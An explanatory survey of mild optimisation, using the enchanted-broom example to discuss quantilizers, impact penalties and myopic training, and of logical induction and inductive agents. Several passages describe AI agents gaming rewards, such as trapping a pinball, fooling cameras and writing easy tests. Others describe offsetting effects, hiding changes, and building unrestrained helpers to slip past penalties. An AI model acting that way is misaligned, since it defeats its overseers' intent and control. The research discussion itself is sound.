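Penalizing the broom for effort has the same problem. Suppose each unit of effort lowers the score by 0.0001. The ordinary plan of using the well takes 10 units and scores 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989. Seizing the buckets takes 1,000 units and scores 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, so the broom uses the well. But suppose it can spend 20 units building a second broom that has no effort penalty and will seize the buckets itself. That scores 0.999 − 0.002 = 0.997, so the broom builds it. Arbital compares this to how someone clever enough eventually gets lazy and builds a machine to do the work, since building it takes only a bounded amount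 of effort.

A machine can also contain an unrestrained part from the start. Soares gives the example of a subprocess that tries to optimise the system's memory use without limit, whatever the whole system's goal. So a good definition of a limited goal has to cover both the agent's components and anything the agent builds.

### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed an agent that satisfices in a more careful way. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one at random in proportion to the base distribution. Taylor called this a quantilizer. If *D* is the base distribution and *Q* the quantilizer's, then for every action *a*

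*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

The quantilizer discards the lower part of the distribution and scales up what is left, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

expected cost under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under *D*

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that drawing from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times as high.

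To apply this to the cauldron, we can use the plans apprentices would choose as the base distribution. One apprentice in 10,000 would seize the town's buckets. That plan scores higher than any other and causes damage of 50, while all the other plans are harmless.

| How the broom chooses | Chance that it seizes the buckets | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the apprentices (*q* = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
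| Top 10% (*q* = 0.1) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Top 1% (*q* = 0.01) | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| Top 0.01% (*q* = 0.0001) | Certain | 50 |
| Maximises | Certain | 50 |

Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is probably safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples, but a hard search for the "best" apple by a faulty standard may select the rotten one.

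Quantilizers also partly address the delegation problem. If people almost never build unrestrained agents, a quantilizer that samples from human actions will rarely build one either. Arbital treats this as the important idea in Taylor's proposal, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid rewriting itself as a maximiser or building a separate one.

All of this depends on the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where people would get one they could trust. A distribution of human actions seems reasonable for filling cauldrons, but it contains few or no useful actions for jobs that no person can do, such as designing a drug beyond any chemist's ability. Arbital raises a related worry that, in the long run, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of a good future if that future is very unlikely on present trends, because it avoids making unlikely outcomes too likely.

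Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If a broom with *q* = 0.1 makes ten separate draws, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among the apprentices. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to whole policies for a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. It represents the unknown cost as an unknown penalty in the reward and includes a polynomial-time algorithm. This makes the method easier to use over many steps, though someone still has to supply a trustworthy starting distribution.

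Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee applies. He divides an agent's true performance into the reward its designer wrote down and an unwritten part. Suppose the unwritten part can only lower performance, and lowers the demonstrators' performance by at most *k* on average. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least its expected written reward minus *k*/*q*, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

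The guarantee disappears if actions can also have large hidden benefits. If the top tenth of actions each have a hidden loss of 9,000 and all the others a hidden benefit of 1,000, the demonstrators do no net harm on average. But a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 draws only from the top tenth and loses 9,000 every time. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. When losses have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, and quantilizing is worse than both. An AI with far-reaching effects could easily be in one of these situations.

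Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated environments where the written reward differed from the real aim:

- In Mountain Car, the car got its reward for being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach a finish line quickly. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot got its reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to keep moving. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
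- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, but Carey counted it as cheating to trap the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there. The maximiser trapped the ball.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true performance in all three environments, but they beat plain imitation of the human players only in Hopper. There, the strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, did much better than imitation, while the more lenient ones barely improved on it. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory would suggest nearly the opposite, since its guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. Carey points out that his systems learned from samples of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer. The three environments are small, but the results are a reason to be cautious about expecting quantilizers to offer both the safety of imitation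 and most of the benefits of maximising.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rejects this whole approach because weakening optimisation across the board makes an agent worse at everything. The plan accepts the intuition that an agent has to optimise harder to discover a way of cheating than to find the intended behaviour, but it does not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance. This objection is strong for a company with competitors, but weaker for a task like filling the cauldron, where 0.99 was already good enough.

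### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty lets the agent optimise but charges it for changing the world. In its simplest form, a plan's score is

score = expected utility − λ × distance between the resulting world and a baseline

where λ sets the size of the charge. The attraction is that "big impact" may be much easier to define than "bad impact", which depends on everything people value. If the agent avoids all big impacts, or asks its user about them, it avoids the bad ones too.

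Suppose the ordinary plan, going to the well, changes the world by 1 unit and seizing the buckets changes it by 50. With λ = 0.001, the plans score 0.989 and 0.949, so the broom goes to the well. With λ = 0.0001, they score 0.9899 and 0.994, so it seizes the buckets. With λ = 1, even the ordinary plan scores below zero, so the broom does nothing. Someone has to choose λ without knowing all the plans a cleverer broom might think of.

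Choosing the baseline is harder. If the baseline is the world as it was when the broom started, then the fire burning down and the sorcerer waking up both count as changes, so the broom has a reason to prevent them even though it didn't cause them. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, an agent freezes everything within reach to minimise change.

The designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the broom had done nothing. The broom then has no reason to keep the fire from burning down. But without the broom the cauldron would have been empty all afternoon, so the broom can reduce its penalty by making sure the cauldron is full at 1 pm and emptying it a minute later. Yudkowsky uses the term "offsetting" for this kind of behaviour, in which an agent cancels the good effects its users wanted. A penalty that counts only visible changes also rewards the agent for hiding changes.

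Later proposals changed what the penalty measures. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under the baseline, so it penalizes breaking a vase more than moving it. Attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, which discourages both destroying options and gaining power. Both measures match what people mean by a side effect better than a raw count of changes does, but both still need a baseline.

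Delegation causes trouble here as well. Suppose the penalty depends on what the broom itself could do later. If the broom makes a second broom that ignores the first one's instructions, the penalty doesn't increase, even if the second broom can flood the town, because the first broom's abilities haven't grown. Yudkowsky similarly says that if someone presses the abort button on a task-based AGI while it is partway through building tiny machines, the machines have to stop too.

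### Aiming for a range, and judging one step at a time

A satisficer has a minimum but no maximum, so an obvious improvement is to add one. Mickey could ask for a probability of success between 0.95 and 0.995. The ordinary plan, at 0.99, qualifies, but seizing the buckets, at 0.999, exceeds the maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) pursues this kind of design, in which an agent meets aspirations on several criteria without maximising any of them. For example, Mickey could add a second aspiration that less than a litre of water ends up on the floor on average.

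Limits on averages are a weak restraint, however. A broom that seizes the buckets 99% of the time and otherwise does nothing succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989, which is within the range. A 1-in-1,000 chance of spilling 500 litres averages half a litre, so it is also allowed. An aspiration usefully makes extreme plans unnecessary, but something else has to rule them out.

Another approach, myopic training, limits how far ahead it rewards an agent for planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, an early step gets credit for any reward it leads to later. If seizing the buckets at nine o'clock leads to a full cauldron at one, training strengthens the habit of seizing buckets. Myopic training makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so it does not reinforce the early steps of a plan whose reward comes later.

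A agent that is only short-sighted might never take steps whose benefits come later. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) therefore combined short-sightedness with approval, in a method called MONA. An overseer judges whether each step looks sensible in view of the longer plan, so the foresight comes from the overseer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the method can prevent language-model agents from cheating in ways that take several steps. One test case was test-driven development, in which tests are written before the code. An agent rewarded for passing its own tests has a reason to write easy ones. With myopic training, the later success adds nothing to the reward for writing an easy test, and the overseer can disapprove of that step.

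Of the methods here, this one fits most easily into how companies already train AI systems. The plan favours it over weakening optimisation generally because it needn't reduce performance within the horizon. But it limits only one of the five things in the table. One short step can still do a lot of damage, and an overseer who misunderstands a step may approve it. The agent also gives up any good strategy whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognise as good.

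### Restraint from other goals

All these repairs add a restraint to a goal that has none. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggests that some goals are already restrained. Its example is a person whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake, and who doesn't care whether the oven melts once the cake is done. The baker has no cocoa powder and has to buy some. Buying cocoa is an instrumental goal, a means to the cake, and melting the oven or smashing the eggs in the process would defeat its purpose. The instrumental goal therefore comes with an unstated rule against making the rest of the job harder.

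The rule extends to a whole restaurant. A chef who bakes a cake for the restaurant's sake doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or break tools. The other chefs need to know where the eggs are, so each chef has a reason to be predictable and easy to understand. Nearly every job in the kitchen needs clean plates and counter space, so a chef who cares about the restaurant, and not just about one cake, keeps them available for everyone instead of grabbing them.

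Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI needs a final goal. It could treat every goal, including its highest, as if it were a means to some larger goal, and avoid interfering with the resources and conditions that most other goals depend on. They hope that corrigibility would follow from this approach, including the parts of it that nobody has thought to ask for yet.

The broom would behave very differently if it treated filling the cauldron as an errand. If a full cauldron is worth 10 gold pieces to the household, raising the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth 0.09 of a gold piece, while the household and its neighbours lose 50 gold pieces by going without buckets. A commenter on the post made such prices explicit, suggesting that a single mind with many projects could put internal prices on everything, and that respecting other subgoals would amount to respecting a system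 of property rights. Wentworth and Lorell's side of the discussion accepted this as a version of the idea.

The LessWrong user Raelifin objected that the chefs cooperate because they share a goal. Two agents who know they want the same thing will naturally make their actions easy for each other to follow, whether or not their goals are instrumental. Raelifin expected an AI built on the proposal to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything, and saw no reason why it would respect agents with other final goals. The reply was that the restraints would forbid this whenever it interfered with other subgoals, for a wide variety of final goals, so any large-scale building would have to leave the batteries available to others.

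The reply depends on how good the list of "other subgoals" is. One commenter remembered a friend playing loud dance music in the woods at night. The rest of the group thought it harmless because no people were near, but the commenter was thinking of the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. Another observed that the restraints on a chef do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The machine's restraints could similarly fail to protect people if its idea of a typical goal doesn't include theirs. The same commenter thought the idea might still help, because designers might only have to point the AI at a broad region of acceptable goals rather than specify one exactly.

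A separate difficulty is that an instrumental goal gives an agent no reason to be considerate of adversaries in war or law enforcement, where the job is to wreck their plans. Cooperation can break down even in a kitchen. To serve the restaurant, a head chef might close it for renovation, which makes every other chef's immediate goals impossible.

Later in the exchange with Raelifin, a commenter doubted that restraints would work as strict rules, because they tend either to have loopholes or to paralyse the agent. "Keep everything reversible", for example, forbids most ordinary actions if taken literally. A corrigible agent can avoid paralysis by asking the person it works for, but the proposal doesn't necessarily include such a person. The commenter still thought the idea could supply useful rules of thumb. That assessment seems fair, since the proposal has no formal definition yet. Wentworth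 and Lorell suggest looking for one by taking a class of optimisation problems, dividing them into subproblems, writing out the unstated restraints on each, and checking whether the same ones keep appearing.

### Limiting what a system can do

We would not need a theory of how to limit an AI system's goals if the system were too weak to do serious harm. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early-2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes building AI systems that are strong in the abilities a job requires and weak in those that would make them dangerous. He calls the acceptable range the "Goldilocks Zone". Systems above it could have a large effect on the world that nobody can stop, and systems below it are too weak to bring the major benefits people hope for.

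The post asks designers to specify how large the system's effects can be inside and outside its intended domain, and how reliably people can interrupt the effects in each case. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells and miniature organs. It needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at modelling human psychology or at the computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A person or a conventional program checks every experiment for safety before it runs.

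AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is the post's best evidence that useful systems of this kind can exist. The post also cites a reasoning model that could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a research assistant that failed to add four-digit numbers. These examples are weaker evidence because such flaws can disappear with a model's next version, and the post says it isn't clear how long such gaps will last. It also leaves open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists and how stable it is.

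Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains why the zone could be narrow. A general system uses the same underlying machinery to think about cars and planes, so engineers can't simply make it strong at one and weak at the other. Becoming more capable is also useful for nearly any goal, so designers would have to suppress the tendency to do so throughout the system. AlphaFold avoids the difficulty because it isn't general. A laboratory assistant that reads papers, plans and writes code is much closer to a general system, and tools or software added around a model can extend its abilities after training.

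A commenter made the more practical objection that even if bounded systems deliver great benefits, other developers will still build unbounded ones, and that a world sensible enough to stop at bounded systems would already be more cautious than ours. Mateusz answered that the risks and benefits people perceive depend partly on which kinds of AI are available, and that it might be possible to influence this. He also described his systems as too weak to need full corrigibility, so he offers a way to avoid needing a limited goal and leaves open what one is. Altair's question about limited domains, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, is closer to the original problem. He thinks it should be possible, at least in theory, to contain optimisation much as people contain potential energy.

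### How the problem does on the four questions

A solution would be useful to anyone who builds an agent for a task that ends. It would also help with corrigibility, because an agent that has finished its work gains less from resisting shutdown. It wouldn't guarantee neutrality, the property of never giving anything up to change when shutdown is likely to happen. The main doubt is whether engineers need a formal solution. In comments on Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano argued for treating nearly all of the problem as a learning problem. On his view, people reject plans with huge side effects, and the system learns to avoid them. He mentioned a robot that had positioned a block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in its slot, when it was far away. As he recalled, the researchers fixed this by giving the robot information about its joint positions. An AI can probably learn what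 people normally mean by "fill the cauldron". A theory would matter most where a mistake is hard to notice and fix, for example when the agent has built something less restrained than itself.

That also suggests the next step, which is more precise than Kwa's version of the problem. Arbital asks for a way of choosing that has an adjustable degree of mildness and is reflectively stable, so that a mild agent builds only agents at least as mild. Proving that such a rule exists for some simple class of agents, or that it can't, would be a definite result. Any proposed definition could also be tested on cases from the cauldron example. It should accept carrying water from the well, and reject seizing the buckets, building an unrestrained helper, emptying the cauldron at one minute past, and taking the extreme plan 99% of the time. Arbital predicted that progress would come mainly from mathematics,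 because delegation was hard to reproduce in the machine learning systems of its day. Agents that write and run software make experiments on delegation much more practical.

There is no reliable count of the years people have spent on goals with limited scope. In 2017, Soares placed what he considered the most neglected, tractable and important safety problems in the part of an AI system that searches for high-scoring actions, which is also the part that fails in the broom example. Researchers have since worked on the problem and produced theorems about quantilizers and several kinds of impact penalty. Their attempts have repeatedly met the same two obstacles, which are delegation and the need for somebody to specify what counts as normal, whether as a base distribution or as a baseline. Ten more years of new penalty terms would probably meet both again, so a newcomer would do better to work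 on one of the obstacles directly.

The problem scores highest on how much solving it would teach us about agents. The cauldron example shows that a utility function alone doesn't determine whether a goal is bounded, because a maximiser with a function from 0 to 1 keeps working endlessly, while a satisficer with the same function can stop. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, whether a goal is bounded also depends partly on the agent's other goals. For example, people who water their plants usually have other things to do, which gives them a reason to stop.

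## Agents that reason like logical inductors

The enchanted broom compared two probabilities, 0.99 and 0.999, which it had from the start. A real machine would have to compute such probabilities, and would often have to act while still logically uncertain about them. Logical induction is the most successful theory so far of what to believe under logical uncertainty. Kwa's second example is the problem of finding a model of a whole agent that keeps the strengths of logical induction.

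### Prices for mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an example about π to show why probability theory needs a supplement. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so in formal logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain about the digit too, even without calculating it. One could suspend this law until somebody proves the implication, but that doesn't settle what the probability should be in the meantime.

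Their answer is to treat probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%.
2. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems each day. On day *n* it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
3. Traders are programs that see all the prices so far and place orders to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to plan its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change.
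4. A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded sum.
5. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

The exact definition of exploitation uses "worlds". A world *W* labels every statement true or false, and on any given day many worlds are still consistent with the published theorems, as far as simple logic can tell. If *T*ᵢ is the trader's order on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives, the trader exploits the market when the set of values

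{ *W*(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ) : *n* ≥ 1, *W* consistent with the theorems up to day *n* }

has a lower limit but no upper limit.

For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and the theorem prover proves it on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk. By day 100 it has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and it gains another 50 cents each day afterward. A trader can also profit from statements that will never be proved or disproved. If "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B can be proved, then ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

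The market might have to price a series of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, where each digit is so distant that the theorem prover reaches it long after the market must set a price. If the market charged 30 cents for each claim, a trader could sell a share of each and make 20 cents a share on average, because about one in ten would turn out true and cost the trader a dollar. If the market charged 4 cents, buying would make 6 cents a share on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents. It stays near there until the digit comes within the theorem prover's reach, and then moves to 0 or $1. If 7s were more common in some easily recognised part of the series, traders would bet on that, and the prices would come to reflect it. The 10% figure assumes that no efficient method predicts these digits, which is plausible but unproven.

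### How the algorithm sets prices

Pricing in such a market is circular, because the traders' orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on what the orders will be. For example, the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" is true and worth a dollar at any price below 50 cents, so traders buy it. At 50 cents or more, it is false and worthless, so they sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would trade at every price. The smoothness condition rules out such jumps, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

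The algorithm combines the traders into a single firm, gives each a budget, and admits more of them every day. It then looks for prices *p* that the firm's order *T*(*p*) leaves unchanged:

*p* = max(0, min(1, *p* + *T*(*p*)))

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that such prices exist. Suppose there is only one statement and the firm orders *T*(*p*) = 2 × (0.10 − *p*) shares of it. At 4 cents the firm buys 0.12 of a share, so the right-hand side is 0.16 and the equation fails. At 10 cents it orders nothing and the equation holds. If the firm still buys at the solution, the price must already be $1, and if it still sells, the price must be 0, so it can't profit either way.

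A computer can only approximate these prices. The algorithm searches through all finite lists of prices until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day *n* to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the firm's total gain never exceeds a dollar. The firm is designed so that it will exploit any market that one of its traders could exploit. Since it can't exploit this one, neither can any of its traders.

### What follows from the rule

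Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and then prove that ten more follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. The final prices also follow the rules of probability. Theorems end up at 1, statements the axioms refute end up at 0, and if one statement implies another, the second ends up at least as probable as the first.

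A crude method could achieve much of this by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. The only way to check the claim for input *n* is to run the program, which may take longer than the age of the universe. A logical inductor will nevertheless learn to assign, by day *n*, a probability near 1 to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

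Logical inductors are also well calibrated on any series of statements where the proportion that are true settles in the long run. If a logical inductor keeps assigning about 80% to the statements in such a series, then about 80% of them are true in the long run. The proportion may not settle, and then even correct probabilities can look badly calibrated. Suppose the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the statements in a block are true or false together, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. The right probability for each statement is 50%, but after a block of a billion true statements, most of the statements so far are true, and after the next, larger block of false ones, most are false.

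A logical inductor can handle claims about its own beliefs. Given the statement "the probability of this statement today is below 80%", it learns to assign a probability so close to 80% that no efficient trader can determine whether the probability is above or below 80%. It also expects its later beliefs to be better than its present ones, with some exceptions for paradoxes like this one.

No method can have all 17 properties. One of them is that a reasoner should become certain of a general law as it sees every instance hold, but no computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

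### What logical inductors cost

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Every day it searches through lists of prices by brute force, for a growing number of traders, and it can't focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision.

The other problem, which a faster computer would not fix, is that the guarantees only hold eventually. For any margin of error, there is some day after which the prices stay within it, but the guarantees put no useful limit on when that day comes. Someone could replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the definition only rules out traders making unlimited gains. So we can't infer what a system believes on any particular day from the fact that it is a logical inductor.

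*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* identifies a similar gap from a more practical standpoint. The theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. If a theory did both, researchers could skip any machine learning experiment whose result they could derive from it.

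### What a forecaster lacks

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical statements but has no goals. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, presents it as a first step towards models of rational behaviour. The obvious next step is to build an agent that uses the inductor to estimate the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

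Suppose some traders bet that if the delivery robot takes the ramp, the parcel will be lost. The price of a safe delivery by ramp falls, so the robot takes the lift. As long as the robot avoids the ramp, the bets about it are never settled, and the traders who made them lose nothing. The robot may therefore avoid the ramp forever, even if the ramp is safe.

Garrabrant pointed out that this way of building an agent fails for reasons connected with counterfactuals, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). The agent can avoid this failure by sometimes choosing at random, which settles the neglected bets. The three researchers, like Garrabrant, are reluctant to make randomness a requirement of rationality.

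Kwa left the other requirements for his model open. A reasonable list, on top of good beliefs about unproved mathematics, would be:

- The model chooses actions.
- It learns the effects of actions that it seldom takes.
- Its guarantees take hold by a time that we can calculate.
- A real computer could run it.
- It can reason about other agents of its own kind, which are reasoning about it.

### An auction for decisions

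Oesterheld and colleagues focus on decisions instead of trying to forecast everything. Their "bounded rational inductive agent" faces a series of decision problems, picks one option from each, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for options the agent didn't pick, which avoids the question of what would have happened if it had picked them.

The agent considers a list of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent itself picks an option and estimates its reward. It is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

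- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. It has to go on testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 0.6 and the value, 0 or 1, of a very distant binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which it can't do. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. This promise is always correct, so evidence against the hypothesis can't build up, and the agent's estimate of what it will earn must eventually reach 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must then earn 0.6 on average. Betting on the digit earns only about 0.5, so the agent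 must learn to take the sure payment almost always. If the sure payment were 0.4, following a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 would earn more than 0.49 on average, and the agent would have to learn to choose the digit.

The agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than it owns. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis goes bankrupt if it overpromises, but not if it keeps its promises. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another chance.

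Running the auction takes little more time than computing the hypotheses. If computing a hypothesis takes time *g*(*t*) in round *t*, the agent needs *g*(*t*) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as its designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no such agent can run as fast as the hypotheses it covers.

They also prove that if one option in each problem demonstrably pays at least a certain amount, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. The same holds if an option's payoffs look random to the agent and have a known average. This lets the agent handle problems that refer to the agent itself. In one such problem, option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program would choose A and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would contradict itself, because whichever option it expected to choose, the other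 would be better. The inductive agent learns that it gets 0.5 when it takes A and nothing when it takes B.

The method has a serious drawback for any agent that can break things. If a hypothesis predicts a great reward for driving down the stairs, our delivery robot has to test it repeatedly, at growing intervals, and the theory assumes that there will always be another round. The robot also chooses actions only for the current round's reward, so it would not learn to charge its battery today to make deliveries tomorrow.

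The guarantees also set no limit on how long the agent takes to meet them. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis number *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always pays 0.5, hypothesis 10 recommends one that always pays 1, and both promise exactly those payoffs. Hypothesis 10 starts with nothing and needs more than 0.5 to win its first auction. Its savings are 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to pass 0.5. With an allowance of 1/(√*n* × *i*²), it would need only about 660 rounds. The proof works for both allowances, although the first makes the agent useless and the second might make it practical.

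### Agents that predict one another

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two inductive agents playing against each other can settle on nearly any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure with a fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the agents can learn to cooperate, whereas some standard learning methods always end in mutual defection. But the agents could also settle on something very close to mutual defection, and the theorem doesn't predict which outcome they will reach.

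Game theorists have long wanted a model in which players form beliefs about each other, respond as well as they can, and turn out to have had reasonable beliefs. AIXI looks like a natural starting point, but its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another copy of it. AIXI considers only computable environments, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Because AIXI itself isn't computable, an environment that contains a second copy isn't either.

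This is an instance of the "grain of truth" problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. They showed that players who repeat a game will learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs give some probability to what the others actually do. In such an equilibrium, each player does nearly as well as possible given the others' strategies. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

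Small classes are easy to find. One example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round and then defect, but defect forever as soon as the opponent does. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies can respond optimally with another from the same class. But this class only covers one known game and a very narrow range of opponents, and several impossibility results suggested that nobody would do much better.

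*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for a class that includes every computable strategy. It uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is a hypothetical device that gives a program answers it couldn't compute alone. A program can query this one about whether the probability that a program *T* outputs *a* is greater than *p*. The oracle returns yes if it is greater, no if it is smaller, and may return a random answer if they are equal. *T* may also query the oracle.

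The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output *a*, and then does the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs *a* exactly half the time, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. The logical inductor handles its paradoxical statement similarly, by settling on a price so near the threshold that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

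With a shared oracle, players avoid the infinite regress of simulating each other simulating each other. Wyeth and colleagues prove that best responses stay within the players' class, and that players in a known repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In unknown games, players use Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and acts on it for a while. This makes them explore, whereas a player that always takes the action it believes best may consider exploring too dangerous and never learn otherwise.

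*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that predict themselves. It starts from Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Self-AIXI models itself but doesn't treat itself as part of its environment. The paper calls such an agent "decoupled" and develops an embedded alternative that predicts its actions and observations together. It also proposes a framework called the "reflective universal inductor" and shows that either this framework or a reflective oracle can give Self-AIXI the grain of truth it needs.

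These are impressive solutions to an old problem, but they don't provide an agent that anyone can run. The strategies of Wyeth and colleagues are limit-computable, so a program can produce better and better approximations but can never determine how good the current one is. All the players must also use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles are possible, and their answers can differ where a program never halts or where the rule permits randomness, so sharing one settles part of the coordination problem in advance.

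### Hypotheses with gaps

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is designed for embedded agents. Its hypotheses can describe some parts of the world and leave the rest unspecified, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to everything the agent might see. Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, roughly all those that agree with what the hypothesis does specify.

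The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. For a single hypothesis *H*, the simplest version of the rule is to choose the action *a* that maximises

min over *P* in *H* of E_P[*U* | *a*]

where E_P[*U* | *a*] is the expected utility of the action under distribution *P*. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the east door is open half the time. The west door depends on a guard whose habits it can't model, so its hypothesis states only that the chance is somewhere between 30% and 90%. A Bayesian that spread its belief evenly over this range would put the chance at 60% and go west. The infra-Bayesian robot plans for 30% and goes east. If experience supports a narrower hypothesis, on which the west door is open at least 70% of the time, it will switch.

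Planning for the worst case gives the agent guarantees that hold whatever happens in the unmodelled part of the world, which may include cleverer agents. It seems too pessimistic, though, for a world that isn't trying to defeat the agent. The size of the sets controls how cautious the agent is, so the choice of starting hypotheses matters a lot.

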